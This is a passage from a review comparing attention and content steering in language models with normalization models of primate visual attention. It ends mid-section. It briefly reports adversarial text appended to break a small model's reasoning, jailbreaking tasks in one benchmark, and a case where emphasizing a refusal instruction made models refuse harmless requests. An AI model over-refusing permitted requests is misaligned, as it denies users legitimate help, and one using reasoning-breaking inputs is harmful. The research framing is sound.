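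How much the learned directions matter depends on the task. With random projections in every head, Qwen3 8B still preferred the new fact 95 percent of the time. One likely reason is that a random projection preserves, on average, a fixed fraction of the product between query and key, so adding it back acts much like enlarging the key. Almost any amplification is enough for the new fact. The learned directions mattered more in a task that required rewriting every pronoun in a biography, where the random version cut Qwen3 4B's score from 90.5 to 37.0, while SEKA raised it to 93.3.

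A variant called AdaSEKA learns four sets of directions from four datasets and blends them according to how well each matches the query at the prompt's last token. It helped most where the model was weakest. On a less strict score for the pronoun task, Gemma 3 4B got 41 without steering, 82 with SEKA and 94 with AdaSEKA, while Qwen3 8B already scored 98.0 and had little room to improve.

### Instructions and context as competing rules

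Guardieiro and colleagues also give a theory of why boosting works. It builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that models a transformer layer as a system applying if-then rules. The system's state is a list of statements, each true or false. When a rule's conditions are true, it adds its conclusion to the state. Some rules come from the instruction, and the rest from the user's question, other context and the text generated so far.

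Suppose m instruction rules and k other rules apply at some step, and the model attends to all of them equally. A bias B on the instruction rules gives each of them a weight of

e^B / (m e^B + k),

and each competing rule a weight of

1 / (m e^B + k).

The ratio is e^B for any m and k. With B = 2.3, each instruction rule counts about ten times as much as each competing rule, whereas previously they counted equally.

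To erase a fact or force in a false one, a competing rule has to push harder than before by a factor of (m e^B + k) / (m + k), where m is the number of rules on the instruction's side and k is the number competing with it. With e^B = 10 and one rule on each side, the factor is 5.5 rather than 10. With nine competing rules it is 1.9, and with 99 it is 1.09. In the theory, every generation step adds a competing rule, so the protection a fixed bias gives fades as the answer gets longer.

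Too large a boost can suppress details the answer needs, because some competing rules carry those details and their weights share the same denominator. In the theory, a new fact becomes true only if the rules supporting it contribute at least 2/3, where each rule contributes its attention weight times a constant μ. Suppose μ is 10 and there are one instruction rule and four others, one of which carries a needed detail. Without a bias, the rule with the detail contributes 10/5, or 2. At e^B = 10 it contributes 10/14, or 0.71, which is still above the threshold. At e^B = 20 it contributes only 10/24, or 0.42, so the detail doesn't reach the answer.

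A small model trained on logic puzzles behaved much as predicted. The researchers appended text designed to break its reasoning. When B was larger, they had to repeat that text more times before it worked. Accuracy on clean puzzles fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent at B = 2.5.

The e^B ratio holds in any head for tokens that started with equal scores, but inferring influence from the weights requires more assumptions. Real prompts don't break up into if-then rules of equal standing, and tokens differ in their values as well as their weights. InstABoost also acts in every layer, so its effects compound. The theory predicts the direction of each effect better than its size.

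*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loss of context by scaling value vectors instead of attention weights. For the head that gives the instruction 5 percent of its attention, multiplying the instruction's value vectors by 10 raises the instruction's effective weight to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the prompt at 0.95. InstABoost with the same factor gives weights of 0.34 and 0.66. Both methods mix instruction and context in the same proportions, so the head's outputs point in the same direction, but the scaled-value output is 1.45 times as long. InstABoost therefore adds less context to the residual stream.

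Zeng and colleagues tested this form of content steering on prompts where the system message and the user give conflicting instructions, amplifying the system message and shrinking the user's instruction. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message 6.8 percent of the time without steering and 83.5 percent with it. In a similar test, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message brought the rate to only 10.8 percent.

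### The 15-task experiment

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with PASTA, SpotLight, five content methods and plain instructions on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 15 tasks asked for an answer in a given emotion, and four asked the model to act as if it sought power or wealth. Two asked factual questions, one tested whether the model could continue a toxic sentence politely, and two concerned jailbreaking. The table gives success rates for all but the jailbreaking tasks, and its last column shows the best content method for each type of task.

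| Task type | No instruction | Instruction alone | InstABoost | SpotLight | PASTA | Best content method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.160 | 0.860 | 0.925 | 0.790 | 0.885 | 0.585 |
| Emotion | 0.043 | 0.693 | 0.880 | 0.927 | 0.823 | 0.527 |
| Question answering | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Toxicity | 0.050 | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.480 |

Attention steering methods need a written instruction to emphasize, and that instruction alone outperforms the best content steering method in every row. Attention steering's large lead over content steering is therefore partly due to the instruction.

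Guardieiro and colleagues do not say whether the content methods also had the instruction in the prompt, but their results suggest that these methods did not. One of them, which steers along the main direction of variation among positive examples, succeeded on 4 to 5 percent of the emotion tasks while the text stayed fluent, the same rate as the model with no instruction. The instruction alone works 69 percent of the time, and a vector weak enough to leave the text fluent probably would not have cancelled its whole effect.

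The fair measure of attention steering is therefore its gain over the instruction alone. For InstABoost, that gain is 0.187 on emotion, 0.065 on persona, zero on question answering and −0.020 on toxicity. The emotion gain is well outside the margin of error, and the toxicity loss is well within it. The persona gain is less certain because the 95 percent intervals overlap slightly.

The gains come from cases where the instruction already worked some of the time. Success rose from 0.50 to 0.92 for fear and from 0.60 to 0.94 for sadness, while surprise stayed at 1.00. For trivia questions, the instruction was to give the correct answer, and boosting it changed nothing, which makes sense because the instruction contains no facts. Results were similar for an older model, Gemma 7B. Its average score across tasks rose from 0.89 to 0.99 for emotion and from 0.46 to 0.60 for persona, with nearly all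 of the persona gain coming from two of the four persona tasks.

The experiment has no condition that combines a steering vector with the written instruction, so it can't properly compare the two kinds of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) includes this combination, but with different models and a different instruction-following test. Across four models, accuracy with the prompt alone ranged from 62 to 86 percent. Adding a constant steering vector raised each model's accuracy by 6 to 16 points and lowered coherence by 0.5 to 4 points. Content steering can therefore also improve on a written instruction. The gains are in the same range as InstABoost's, but the tests differ too much to rank the methods. The same paper trained a content method to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's internal state, and this method outperformed prompting on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

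### Fluency and relevance

A language model graded the outputs of the 15-task experiment for fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. Averaged over the six emotions, the instruction alone scored 1.76, InstABoost 1.74 and PASTA 1.81, while difference-of-means steering scored 1.20. This is the best evidence that reweighting attention disturbs the model less, although not every attention method has this advantage, since SpotLight scored 1.42.

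Steering strength matters for both kinds. When asked to define art while steered toward sadness with a difference-of-means vector, the model stayed fluent and on topic at strength 0.4. At 0.6, it repeated phrases about loss and grief without forming a sentence.

When attention steering goes wrong, the text usually stays readable but stops answering the question. The model was asked about art and told to answer sadly. With SpotLight's target at 20 percent, it gave a mournful definition of art. At 40 percent, it described its own sadness and never mentioned art. Guardieiro and colleagues found that relevance dropped steeply as they strengthened SpotLight but only slightly as they strengthened InstABoost. The 40 percent setting is higher than any they allowed when tuning SpotLight for the main results, so it shows where the method breaks down rather than how it normally performs.

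They attribute the loss to SpotLight leaving too little attention for the question, but that can't fully explain it. In a head that starts at 5 percent, a 40 percent target gives the instruction 30 percent, while InstABoost at its strongest setting in the same demonstration gives it 50. The two methods differ more in heads that had given the instruction almost no attention, where SpotLight can multiply the instruction's weight several hundred times. Some of those heads probably serve other purposes, such as tracking the question. Zhang and colleagues gave the same reason for steering only selected heads in PASTA.

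InstABoost can also make answers worse. Asked to name the world's longest river in a sad tone, the model with the plain instruction named the Nile. The boosted model's printed answer described a river "carrying with it the tears of the past" without naming it. The relevance grade might not reflect this failure, because it measures whether an answer attempts the question, not whether it is correct.

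### When following the format costs the answer

The drawback is clearer in tasks that score the instruction and the answer separately. In the original PASTA experiments, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had to extract a person's occupation and return it as JSON. Steering raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 percent, but the share that also named the right occupation fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent.

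Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, found the same pattern on school-level maths problems with a formatting instruction. Without steering, the model got the format right 79.2 percent of the time and the answer right 82.7 percent of the time. SpotLight raised format accuracy to 98.8 percent but cut answer accuracy to 38.0 percent. With PASTA, format accuracy was 99.2 percent and answer accuracy 48.1 percent. Kang and Kim were promoting a rival method. A second version of SpotLight in their table still got 78.7 percent of answers right, so steering attention doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much.

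Their own method, DIRECTER, checks the steering at every token. It enlarges the instruction's keys, which multiplies each token's score instead of adding to it, and finds the steered model's most likely next token. If the unsteered model gave that token a reasonable probability compared with its own top token, DIRECTER keeps it. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and if nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction. DIRECTER got 99.1 percent of formats and 86.9 percent of answers right. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt did about as well, with 98.9 and 87.1 percent, though the examples lowered performance on long documents.

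Over-focus can also make a model too strict. When Venkateswaran and Contractor emphasized an instruction to decline harmful requests, models refused more harmless requests that sounded harmful as the target rose. *The Safety Operator* (2026) objects that these methods can strengthen an instruction but can't weaken one that causes false refusals. This is true of the methods as published. A negative B would reduce the instruction's share of attention, but someone would still have to decide when to apply it.

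### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

The case for attention steering assumes that the model failed to follow an instruction because it gave the instruction too little attention. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite a sceptical 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not explanation*. The sceptics have some support, because even a large shift of weight between two tokens with the same value vector leaves a single head's output unchanged.

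In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) marked the question or the source text in reading-comprehension prompts with asterisks, quotation marks or tags, and found that accuracy could rise without the marked text receiving more attention. In GPT-2 Large, switching from asterisks to quotation marks around the question raised accuracy from 22.1 to 29.7 percent, while average attention to the question stayed at 0.0078. In other cases accuracy rose as attention fell. However, the measure was crude because it averaged attention over every head and layer of two small, old models, which could easily hide a change in the few heads that matter.

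The usual reply to the sceptics is that steering is an intervention, while an attention map is only an observation. PASTA and InstABoost change only the attention and leave the prompt and trained weights unchanged. If Llama 3 8B then answers sadly 94 percent of the time instead of 60, the change in attention caused the difference.

The case for attention steering also needs evidence that low attention caused the failures it repairs. Raising attention may instead compensate for a failure that began elsewhere, for instance in an MLP that represented the instruction poorly. This is a real possibility with PASTA, which can raise an instruction's share of a head's attention from 5 to 84 percent, far more than the head would give it by itself. SpotLight's 10 percent target is closer to correcting a shortfall. A better test would measure the instruction's share of attention when the same model succeeds,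 then check whether restoring that share, and no more, repairs the failures.

Simpler changes to the prompt can work nearly as well as steering attention. Across four models and three datasets, Shaier and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.2 percent with no emphasis, 48.7 with a tag reading "emphasize" around the text and 49.4 with PASTA. Without emphasis, putting the source text before the question instead of after it raised the average by 13 points. Newer models also respond better to ordinary markup. Qwen3 14B scored 90.9 percent with double asterisks and 90.3 with SEKA when identifying people's occupations. A model that underweights part of its prompt may therefore need only a better layout, if whoever runs it controls the prompt.

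Zeng and colleagues take a middle position on what attention weights mean. They credit each token with its attention weight multiplied by how strongly its value vector favours the next word, and they steer only heads where the user's instruction gets more credit than the system message. The credit measures only a head's direct contribution to the first word of the answer, not what later layers do with the head's output.

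## Gain and normalization in primate visual attention

Neuroscientists studied how attention changes a signal decades before language models existed. In a typical experiment, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central spot while attending to an object off to one side, and an electrode records the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of a single neuron in its visual cortex. The image on the screen is the same whichever object the monkey attends to, so a change in firing reflects attention. In a few related experiments, researchers passed current through the electrode to put a signal into the cortex, which is closer to steering content.

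Each visual neuron responds to a limited part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals, have small receptive fields. Neurons in V4, a later area, have larger receptive fields and often respond to orientation or colour, while neurons in area MT respond to the direction of motion. A neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate against orientation or direction. The neuron fires most to its preferred stimulus and least to its null stimulus, which is often motion in the opposite direction.

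### Scaling a tuning curve

McAdams and Maunsell recorded from 262 V4 neurons in two monkeys for *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons in Macaque* (1999). A striped patch appeared inside the neuron's receptive field and a coloured patch outside it. In some blocks of trials the monkey had to judge whether two successive striped patches had the same orientation, and in others whether two coloured patches had the same colour. The researchers measured the neuron's response to 12 stripe orientations during each task.

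For the 197 neurons with a clear tuning curve in both tasks, attending to the stripes raised the height of the curve by a median of 26 percent. In one neuron it rose from 40 to 57 spikes per second. The width of the curves and the preferred orientation did not change systematically.

To test whether attention multiplied the responses or added to them, McAdams and Maunsell plotted the average response to each orientation with attention against the response without it. Adding a fixed number of spikes would shift a line with a slope of one upward, while multiplying the driven response would give a steeper line that starts at the resting rate. The points fell almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 1.32 that passed through the resting rate. Attention therefore acted as a gain on the response to the stimulus and left the median resting rate unchanged at 3.6 spikes per second.

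An earlier study by Spitzer and colleagues found that attention narrowed tuning curves. McAdams and Maunsell also found 42 neurons whose curves seemed to narrow, by 51 percent on average, but the neurons' unattended responses were too weak to fit a curve reliably. When the researchers averaged all 65 poorly fitted neurons to reduce the noise, attention more than doubled the height of the curve and hardly changed its width.

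Individual neurons varied a lot around these averages. Attention significantly changed the firing of only 55 percent of the V4 neurons. In V1 the median increase was 8 percent, and small differences in eye position could account for some of it.

### Attending to a feature

The two tasks in that experiment differed in both where the monkey attended and what it attended to. Treue and Martínez-Trujillo separated these two factors in MT. They showed one patch of moving dots inside the receptive field and another in the opposite half of the visual field. Reynolds and Heeger (2009) review this work at length in *The Normalization Model of Attention*.

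When both patches moved in the same direction, shifting attention into the receptive field raised the tuning curve by about 10 percent without narrowing it. In a second experiment, the monkey always attended to the outside patch, while the patch inside the receptive field kept moving in the neuron's preferred direction. The neuron fired about 13 percent more when the outside patch also moved in the preferred direction than when it moved in the opposite one. Compared with trials on which neither patch mattered, firing rose by about 5 percent when the outside patch moved in the preferred direction and fell by about 6 percent when it moved in the opposite one.

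Treue and Martínez-Trujillo proposed that a neuron's gain depends on how well its preferences match the attended stimulus, with location treated as one more feature. Attention would therefore raise the gain of some neurons and lower that of others. In a later study, they found that attention strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer the attended direction and weakens those of neurons that prefer the opposite direction, which sharpens the pattern of activity across the population.

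### Two stimuli in one receptive field

Attention affects a neuron's response most when two stimuli fall within the neuron's receptive field. In 1985 Moran and Desimone trained monkeys to attend to one location and ignore another. When both locations lay within the receptive field of a neuron in V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, the response to the ignored stimulus fell sharply. They found no effect of attention in V1.

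In *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, also from 1999, Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone separated the influence of attention from the influence of the two stimuli on each other. While the monkey attended elsewhere, they showed a reference bar, a probe bar or both inside the neuron's receptive field, using bars in four orientations and four colours. Adding the probe usually moved the neuron's response toward the level the probe evoked alone, so a probe that evoked a weak response lowered the response to a reference that evoked a strong one. When the monkey then attended to one bar of the pair, the response moved toward the level that bar evoked alone.

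Attending to a poor stimulus in a neuron's receptive field can therefore lower the neuron's firing. Multiplying the neuron's output by a gain that is always greater than one could not do that. Attention also has much larger effects when two stimuli share the receptive field than when there is only one. When Treue and Martínez-Trujillo put two moving patches in one MT receptive field, switching attention between them changed the height of the tuning curve by about 60 percent, compared with 10 percent when attention moved into the receptive field from outside.

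### The Reynolds and Heeger model

Divisive normalization is an older idea, introduced to explain why responses in V1 level off as contrast rises and why a second stimulus suppresses the response to a first. Each neuron's input is divided by the pooled activity of many other neurons plus a constant. Reynolds and Heeger added attention to this scheme by multiplying the inputs before the division:

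R = A E / (S + s)

S = average of A E over a broad pool of neurons

E is the drive that the stimulus gives the neuron. A is the attention field, which is 1 for most neurons and larger for those whose location or preferred feature the animal attends to. S is the suppressive drive, and s is a constant that sets the contrast at which a neuron's response levels off. The full model also subtracts a threshold, below which the neuron does not fire. Attention raises both the numerator and the denominator because A enters both the neuron's own drive and S.

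Suppose that the stimulus is small and attention is spread widely, so that one gain a applies to every neuron in the pool. If c is the contrast and the maximum response is 1, then

R = a c / (a c + s).

At c = s, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the response from 0.50 to 0.67. At c = 10s, the same doubling raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95, because the denominator grows nearly as fast as the numerator.

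If the gain a is instead applied outside the division, the response is R = a c / (c + s), and doubling the gain doubles the response at every contrast c.

| Contrast | Without attention | Gain inside the division, a = 2 | Gain outside the division, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| s | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10s | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.82 |

Neuroscientists call the first pattern contrast gain, because doubling a has the same effect as doubling the contrast. The curve of response against contrast shifts left, and its ceiling doesn't change. They call the second pattern response gain, because it stretches the whole curve upward, including the ceiling. The two are nearly indistinguishable at very low contrast, so an experiment has to include high-contrast stimuli to tell them apart.

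An earlier model by Boynton placed the gain after normalization, so it needed gains below one for some neurons to explain why attention sometimes lowers a response. The Reynolds and Heeger model can explain this with every gain at one or above, because normalization lowers a neuron's firing when attention strengthens its competitors, much as one token's softmax weight falls when another's score rises.

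### When the model predicts each pattern

The same equation can also produce something close to response gain. If the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, attention multiplies the drive from the centre of the stimulus but not the suppression from its surround. The response becomes

R = a c / (a c + b c + s),

where b, between 0 and 1, is the strength of suppression from the surround. Take b = 0.5. Doubling a now raises the response by 84 percent at c = 0.1s, by 43 percent at c = s and by 23 percent at c = 10s. With wide attention, the increases at those contrasts were 83, 33 and 5 percent. The ceiling itself rises, from 0.67 to 0.80, because the unattended surround stays in the denominator without growing.

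Reynolds and Heeger used their normalization model to reconcile two V4 experiments that seemed to conflict. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone recorded from 39 neurons and found that attention had large effects at intermediate contrasts and modest ones at high contrast, which is contrast gain. Williford and Maunsell found that attention increased responses by about 80 percent at low contrast and about 20 percent at high contrast, which is neither pure contrast gain nor pure response gain. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone used small stimuli, whereas Williford and Maunsell used stimuli that filled the receptive field. Williford and Maunsell's monkeys also had to make an accurate eye movement to the target, which may have narrowed their attention.

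This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Neither experiment measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention, and Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the model's parameters, including some for baseline activity, until the simulated curves resembled the recorded ones. Because the model can produce contrast gain, response gain or anything between them, testing it requires controlling both the size of the stimulus and the spread of attention. Later experiments on people controlled both and found the predicted switch between contrast gain and response gain in how well people discriminated orientations.

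With two stimuli in the receptive field, the experimenter has more control. Write P for the preferred stimulus and N for the null one, and let L be the drive that each gives the neuron. A version of the model for this case is

R = (aₚ cₚ Lₚ + aₙ cₙ Lₙ) / (aₚ cₚ + aₙ cₙ + s).

Let the drives be 60 and 10 spikes per second, both contrasts 1, and s = 0.1. With the preferred stimulus alone, doubling its attentional gain raises the response by about 5 percent, from 54.5 to 57.1. With both stimuli present, the response is 33.3 when neither is attended, 41.9 when the preferred one is, and 25.8 when the null one is. Moving attention from the null stimulus to the preferred one raises the response by 62 percent. Attention has a much larger effect with two stimuli because they drive the neuron differently and attention changes their relative weights.

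The model also predicts response gain in one experiment and contrast gain in another very similar one. If the two stimuli always have the same contrast, the denominator is 3c + s whichever one the monkey attends to, so shifting attention produces response gain, changing the response by the same factor, 130/80, at every contrast. If the null stimulus stays at a fixed contrast while the preferred one varies, attending to the null stimulus mostly adds a constant to the denominator, which has the same effect as raising s. The result is contrast gain, which Martínez-Trujillo and Treue had already observed in MT with this design.

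### Lee and Maunsell's test in single neurons

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, ran the experiment with matched contrasts. They also developed a model of their own, in which attention acts only through the normalization signals. If one sets an exponent for nonlinear summation to 1, the response to two stimuli is

R = (N₁ I₁ + N₂ I₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

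I₁ and I₂ are the direct inputs from the two stimuli, and attention does not change them. N₁ and N₂ are normalization signals that determine how much each input counts. Each depends on contrast c and attention a:

N = n₀ + (1 − n₀)(1 − exp(−a k c)).

Here n₀ is a baseline and k sets how fast the signal grows with contrast. An unattended stimulus has a = 1. Once N has nearly reached its maximum, raising a has no further effect, so neurons whose normalization saturates early should show little effect of attention.

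To test this, the researchers recorded from 25 MT neurons in one monkey. One task measured the effect of attention by having the monkey switch attention between preferred and null stimuli of equal contrast. The other measured how strongly normalization weighted the two stimuli when attention did not shift between them. In that task, the monkey attended far outside the receptive field while one stimulus had twice the contrast of the other.

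Shifting attention in the first task produced response gain. The model used four free parameters per neuron to fit all 30 data points from both tasks together, and it explained a median of 95 percent of the variance in average responses. Neurons with stronger normalization also showed stronger effects of attention. The line relating the two passed almost exactly through the origin, as expected if attention acts only through normalization. The correlation remained significant after the researchers controlled for how selective each neuron was for direction.

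This is stronger evidence than a good fit to averaged curves, because the second task measured normalization separately from attention. However, the sample was small, and a correlation across neurons can't prove that attention and normalization share a mechanism. The model also doesn't allow attention to change spontaneous firing, although some experiments have reported such changes. Lee and Maunsell acknowledge that multiplying the normalization signal would have fitted the data about as well as changing its slope.

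### Tuned normalization

Ni, Ray and Maunsell (2012) proposed tuned normalization as a further explanation of why attention affects some MT neurons far more than others. Standard models assume that stimuli of equal contrast contribute equally to the denominator. In tuned normalization, the preferred stimulus contributes more than the null one, by an amount that varies between neurons.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the null stimulus gives no drive, and let w be its weight in the denominator. With both contrasts at 1, the response is

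R = 60 aₚ / (aₚ + w aₙ + 0.1).

When w = 1, attending to the preferred stimulus with a gain of 2 gives 38.7 spikes per second and attending to the null stimulus gives 19.4, a twofold difference. When w = 0.1, the figures are 54.5 and 46.2, only an 18 percent difference. Both neurons have the same attentional gain, but the null stimulus hardly suppresses the response of the neuron with w = 0.1, so attention has little suppression to strengthen or reduce.

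Ni and colleagues found that variation in tuned normalization accounted for much of the variation in how strongly attention affected MT neurons. A neuron whose response changes little when attention shifts may therefore receive the same attentional signal as its neighbours. One would have to measure how the neuron combines two stimuli before concluding that it did not receive the signal.

### Where normalization fits less well

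Support for the models is weaker in other visual areas. Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015), in *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, acknowledge that normalization has been notably successful at explaining how attention interacts with contrast, but note that few studies have tested it against alternatives. They recorded V1 responses in two monkeys to a single bar, with and without 20 surrounding bars that engage normalization. The monkeys attended either to the bar in the receptive field or to a matching one on the other side.

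In some comparisons, attention had stronger effects in neurons with stronger surround effects, which would suggest a shared mechanism. But when Sanayei and colleagues fitted models that let attention enter the normalization pool and models that kept it out, the models that kept it out fitted most neurons better. They tested only one contrast and had to assume a value for the constant in the denominator, although other values led to the same conclusion. V1 receptive fields are also too small to hold two separate stimuli, the condition in which normalization models have succeeded most clearly. Sanayei and colleagues cite a V4 study by Ghose and Maunsell that used two stimuli and attributed attention's effects to normalization in fewer than 40 percent of neurons.

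*Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* (2016) could list only a few studies that had tested normalization models directly on individual neurons. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* (2026) extends the approach to hearing. Its model has an attention field and a suppression field, as the visual model does, but the centres of both can differ from the centre of the neuron's receptive field. That makes sense for an effect that reaches beyond the receptive field, though it also gives the model more freedom to fit the data.

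### Additive effects

Some experiments suggest that attention adds to responses instead of multiplying them. In human brain imaging, attention usually raises responses by the same amount at every contrast, even with nothing on the screen. Thiele and colleagues have also reported additive effects in single neurons, depending on how visible the stimulus was.

Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014) showed in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations* how the imaging result can arise from neurons that follow the normalization model. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which reflects the summed activity of huge numbers of neurons, most of them poorly matched to the stimulus. The researchers scanned five people during a contrast task and estimated that the attention field was about 1.4 times as wide as the region the stimulus drove. When they simulated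 a population with that ratio, neurons well matched to the stimulus showed response gain, while poorly matched ones showed contrast gain.

When attention affects neurons differently, their average response can look as if attention added a constant amount. Suppose attention adds 2, 6 and 10 spikes per second to one neuron at low, medium and high contrast, and 10, 6 and 2 to another. The average increase is 6 at every contrast, though neither neuron's increase is constant. In the simulations, the population average showed an additive offset over a wide range of attention-field sizes. An additive change in a summed signal is therefore weak evidence that attention adds a constant amount to individual neurons' responses. Averaging does not explain Thiele's results, however, because they came from single neurons.

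The normalization model also does well against simpler rules at predicting responses in the human brain. Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, showed 19 people semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, alone or on top of each other. The participants attended to the bodies, the houses or the colour of a central dot. When the pictures overlapped, participants could not separate them by attending to a different place.

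The researchers fitted three models to half of the fMRI data and tested them on the other half. The first added the responses to the two pictures, the second averaged them, and the third used the two-stimulus normalization equation, with attention as a gain on contrast. The normalization model predicted the responses best in all five regions they examined, and was the only model to reproduce the effects of attention. Testing on held-out data matters because the normalization model has more parameters. The result doesn't show how individual neurons behave, because each measurement covers many of them.

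### Experiments that intervene on the brain

Recordings show that neurons fire differently when an animal attends, and that the animal also performs better. They don't show that the change in firing causes the better performance, or where the attentional signal comes from.

Moore and Armstrong (2003) looked for a source of attention's effects in the frontal eye field, which helps plan eye movements. Strong stimulation of a site there moves the eyes to a particular location. The researchers used currents too weak to move the eyes and recorded from V4 neurons whose receptive fields covered that location. Brief stimulation increased the neurons' responses to a visual stimulus. The increase depended on how well the stimulus drove the neuron and on whether competing stimuli appeared outside the receptive field. Stimulating sites that corresponded to other locations could suppress V4 responses.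 These effects resemble those of ordinary attention and suggest that the frontal signal changes the gain of visual input rather than supplying its content.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) intervened on content. Their monkeys watched a noisy field of dots and reported which of two opposite directions the dots moved in. Neurons in MT with similar preferred directions lie close together, so a small current can activate a cluster that prefers one direction. Stimulating such a cluster biased the monkeys' reports toward its preferred direction, much as if more of the dots had been moving that way. The current added evidence for one answer whatever the screen showed, and it shifted reports even when that answer was wrong.

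Zénon and Krauzlis (2012) tested whether the changes in visual cortex are enough for attention to work. They temporarily inactivated part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in orienting to locations, while monkeys tried to detect a change in the motion of an attended patch and ignore changes elsewhere. The monkeys became much worse at the task in the affected part of the visual field, but neurons in MT and the neighbouring area MST still responded more strongly to attended stimuli.

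The cortical changes that usually accompany attention can therefore be intact while attention itself is badly impaired. The experiment does not show whether these changes are necessary, since the researchers did not remove them. But the changes alone do not prove that the animal is selecting the right stimulus, because some later step that depends on the colliculus also has to work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

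An animal can detect more targets because it has become better at telling them from non-targets or because it has become readier to respond. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each trial produces noisy internal evidence and that the animal responds "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

Let H be the hit rate, the share of targets that get a yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that do. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

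sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions of evidence, in units of noise. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower value means the animal says yes more readily.

Suppose a monkey has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Its sensitivity is 2 and its criterion is 0. If hits rise to 93 percent and false alarms to 31 percent, sensitivity is still 2, but the criterion drops to −0.5. If hits rise to 93 percent and false alarms fall to 7 percent, sensitivity rises to 3 and the criterion stays at 0. Because the hit rate is the same in both cases, it can't be used alone to distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

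Adding the same amount of evidence on every trial shifts both distributions equally, so d′ stays the same and the animal says yes more often, exactly as it would with a lower cut-off. Stimulating MT did roughly this, except that the added evidence favored one direction of motion rather than a yes response. Choices alone are not enough to tell whether such a shift came from added evidence or a changed cut-off.

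A gain can improve sensitivity (d′), but only if some of the noise enters after it. If the average evidence for targets and non-targets differs by 2, and independent noise with standard deviation 1 enters both before and after the gain, then a gain of a gives d′ = 2a / √(a² + 1). This is 1.41 for a gain of 1 and 1.79 for a gain of 2. Sensitivity stays below 2 however large the gain, because the gain amplifies the early noise along with the signal.

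Luo and Maunsell (2015) tested whether the neuronal effects of attention accompany changes in sensitivity or in criterion. They showed that a task common in single-neuron studies mixes the two, so the higher hit rate at an attended location could reflect either or both. They then recorded from V4 while monkeys performed a task that changed only one of the two at a time at a given location. V4 responses changed with the monkeys' sensitivity but not with their criterion.

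In a 2018 study of the lateral prefrontal cortex, the same researchers found robust changes in firing when either sensitivity or criterion changed. The criterion therefore has a neuronal counterpart, but not in V4. This may also help explain how inactivating the colliculus could impair behaviour without affecting the visual cortex, if the impairment came partly from losing control of the criterion, which depends on areas outside the visual cortex.

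## Tests suggested by the primate findings, and where the comparison fails

The normalization equation for neurons in visual cortex also describes an attention head after a few substitutions, so the monkey experiments can suggest what each kind of steering should do in a language model. The four tests below are inferences from the algebra and those experiments. No published study seems to present them together, although researchers have run parts of them.

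### A biased head as a normalization equation

Suppose someone adds a bias B to the scores of some favoured tokens, such as the words of an instruction. Write Eⱼ for exp(sⱼ), the exponential of token j's original score, and let Aⱼ be e^B for favoured tokens and 1 for all others. The head then gives token j the weight

aⱼ = Aⱼ Eⱼ / Σᵢ Aᵢ Eᵢ.

The corresponding equation from Reynolds and Heeger is

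R = A E / (S + s),

where S is the average of A E over a pool of neurons and s is a constant. In both equations the gain A appears in the numerator and again in the denominator. The softmax differs in having no constant and in summing over tokens instead of averaging over neurons.

Yang and Wang describe attention in neuroscience models and in machine learning as closely related. They contrast machine attention with gating, which multiplies signals without normalizing them. Gates can open or close for every neuron at once, but a normalized attention head can give one token more weight only by giving the others less.

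The head's output is even closer to Lee and Maunsell's model, in which attention changes the weights of an average but not its inputs. If we replace the direct inputs in that model with value vectors and the normalization signals with Aⱼ Eⱼ, we get the output of a biased head.

Let p be the favoured tokens' share of attention before steering and p′ their share afterwards. Let V be the average value vector of the favoured tokens and W the average for the rest, each weighted by attention. The bias preserves the proportions within each group, so it moves the head's output by

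(p′ − p)(V − W).

Adding a vector u to every value moves the output by u.

| Test | Attention steering | Content steering | Run on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Acts only if the favoured tokens carry different information from the rest | Acts with or without a competing source | Only indirectly |
| Saturation | Fades as the favoured share nears 100 percent | Keeps growing at the site of the change | Only in part |
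| Sensitivity and criterion | Can help the model tell cases apart | Shifts how readily it gives one answer | For added vectors |
| Freezing attention weights | Effect disappears | Effect survives | For added vectors |

### Competition

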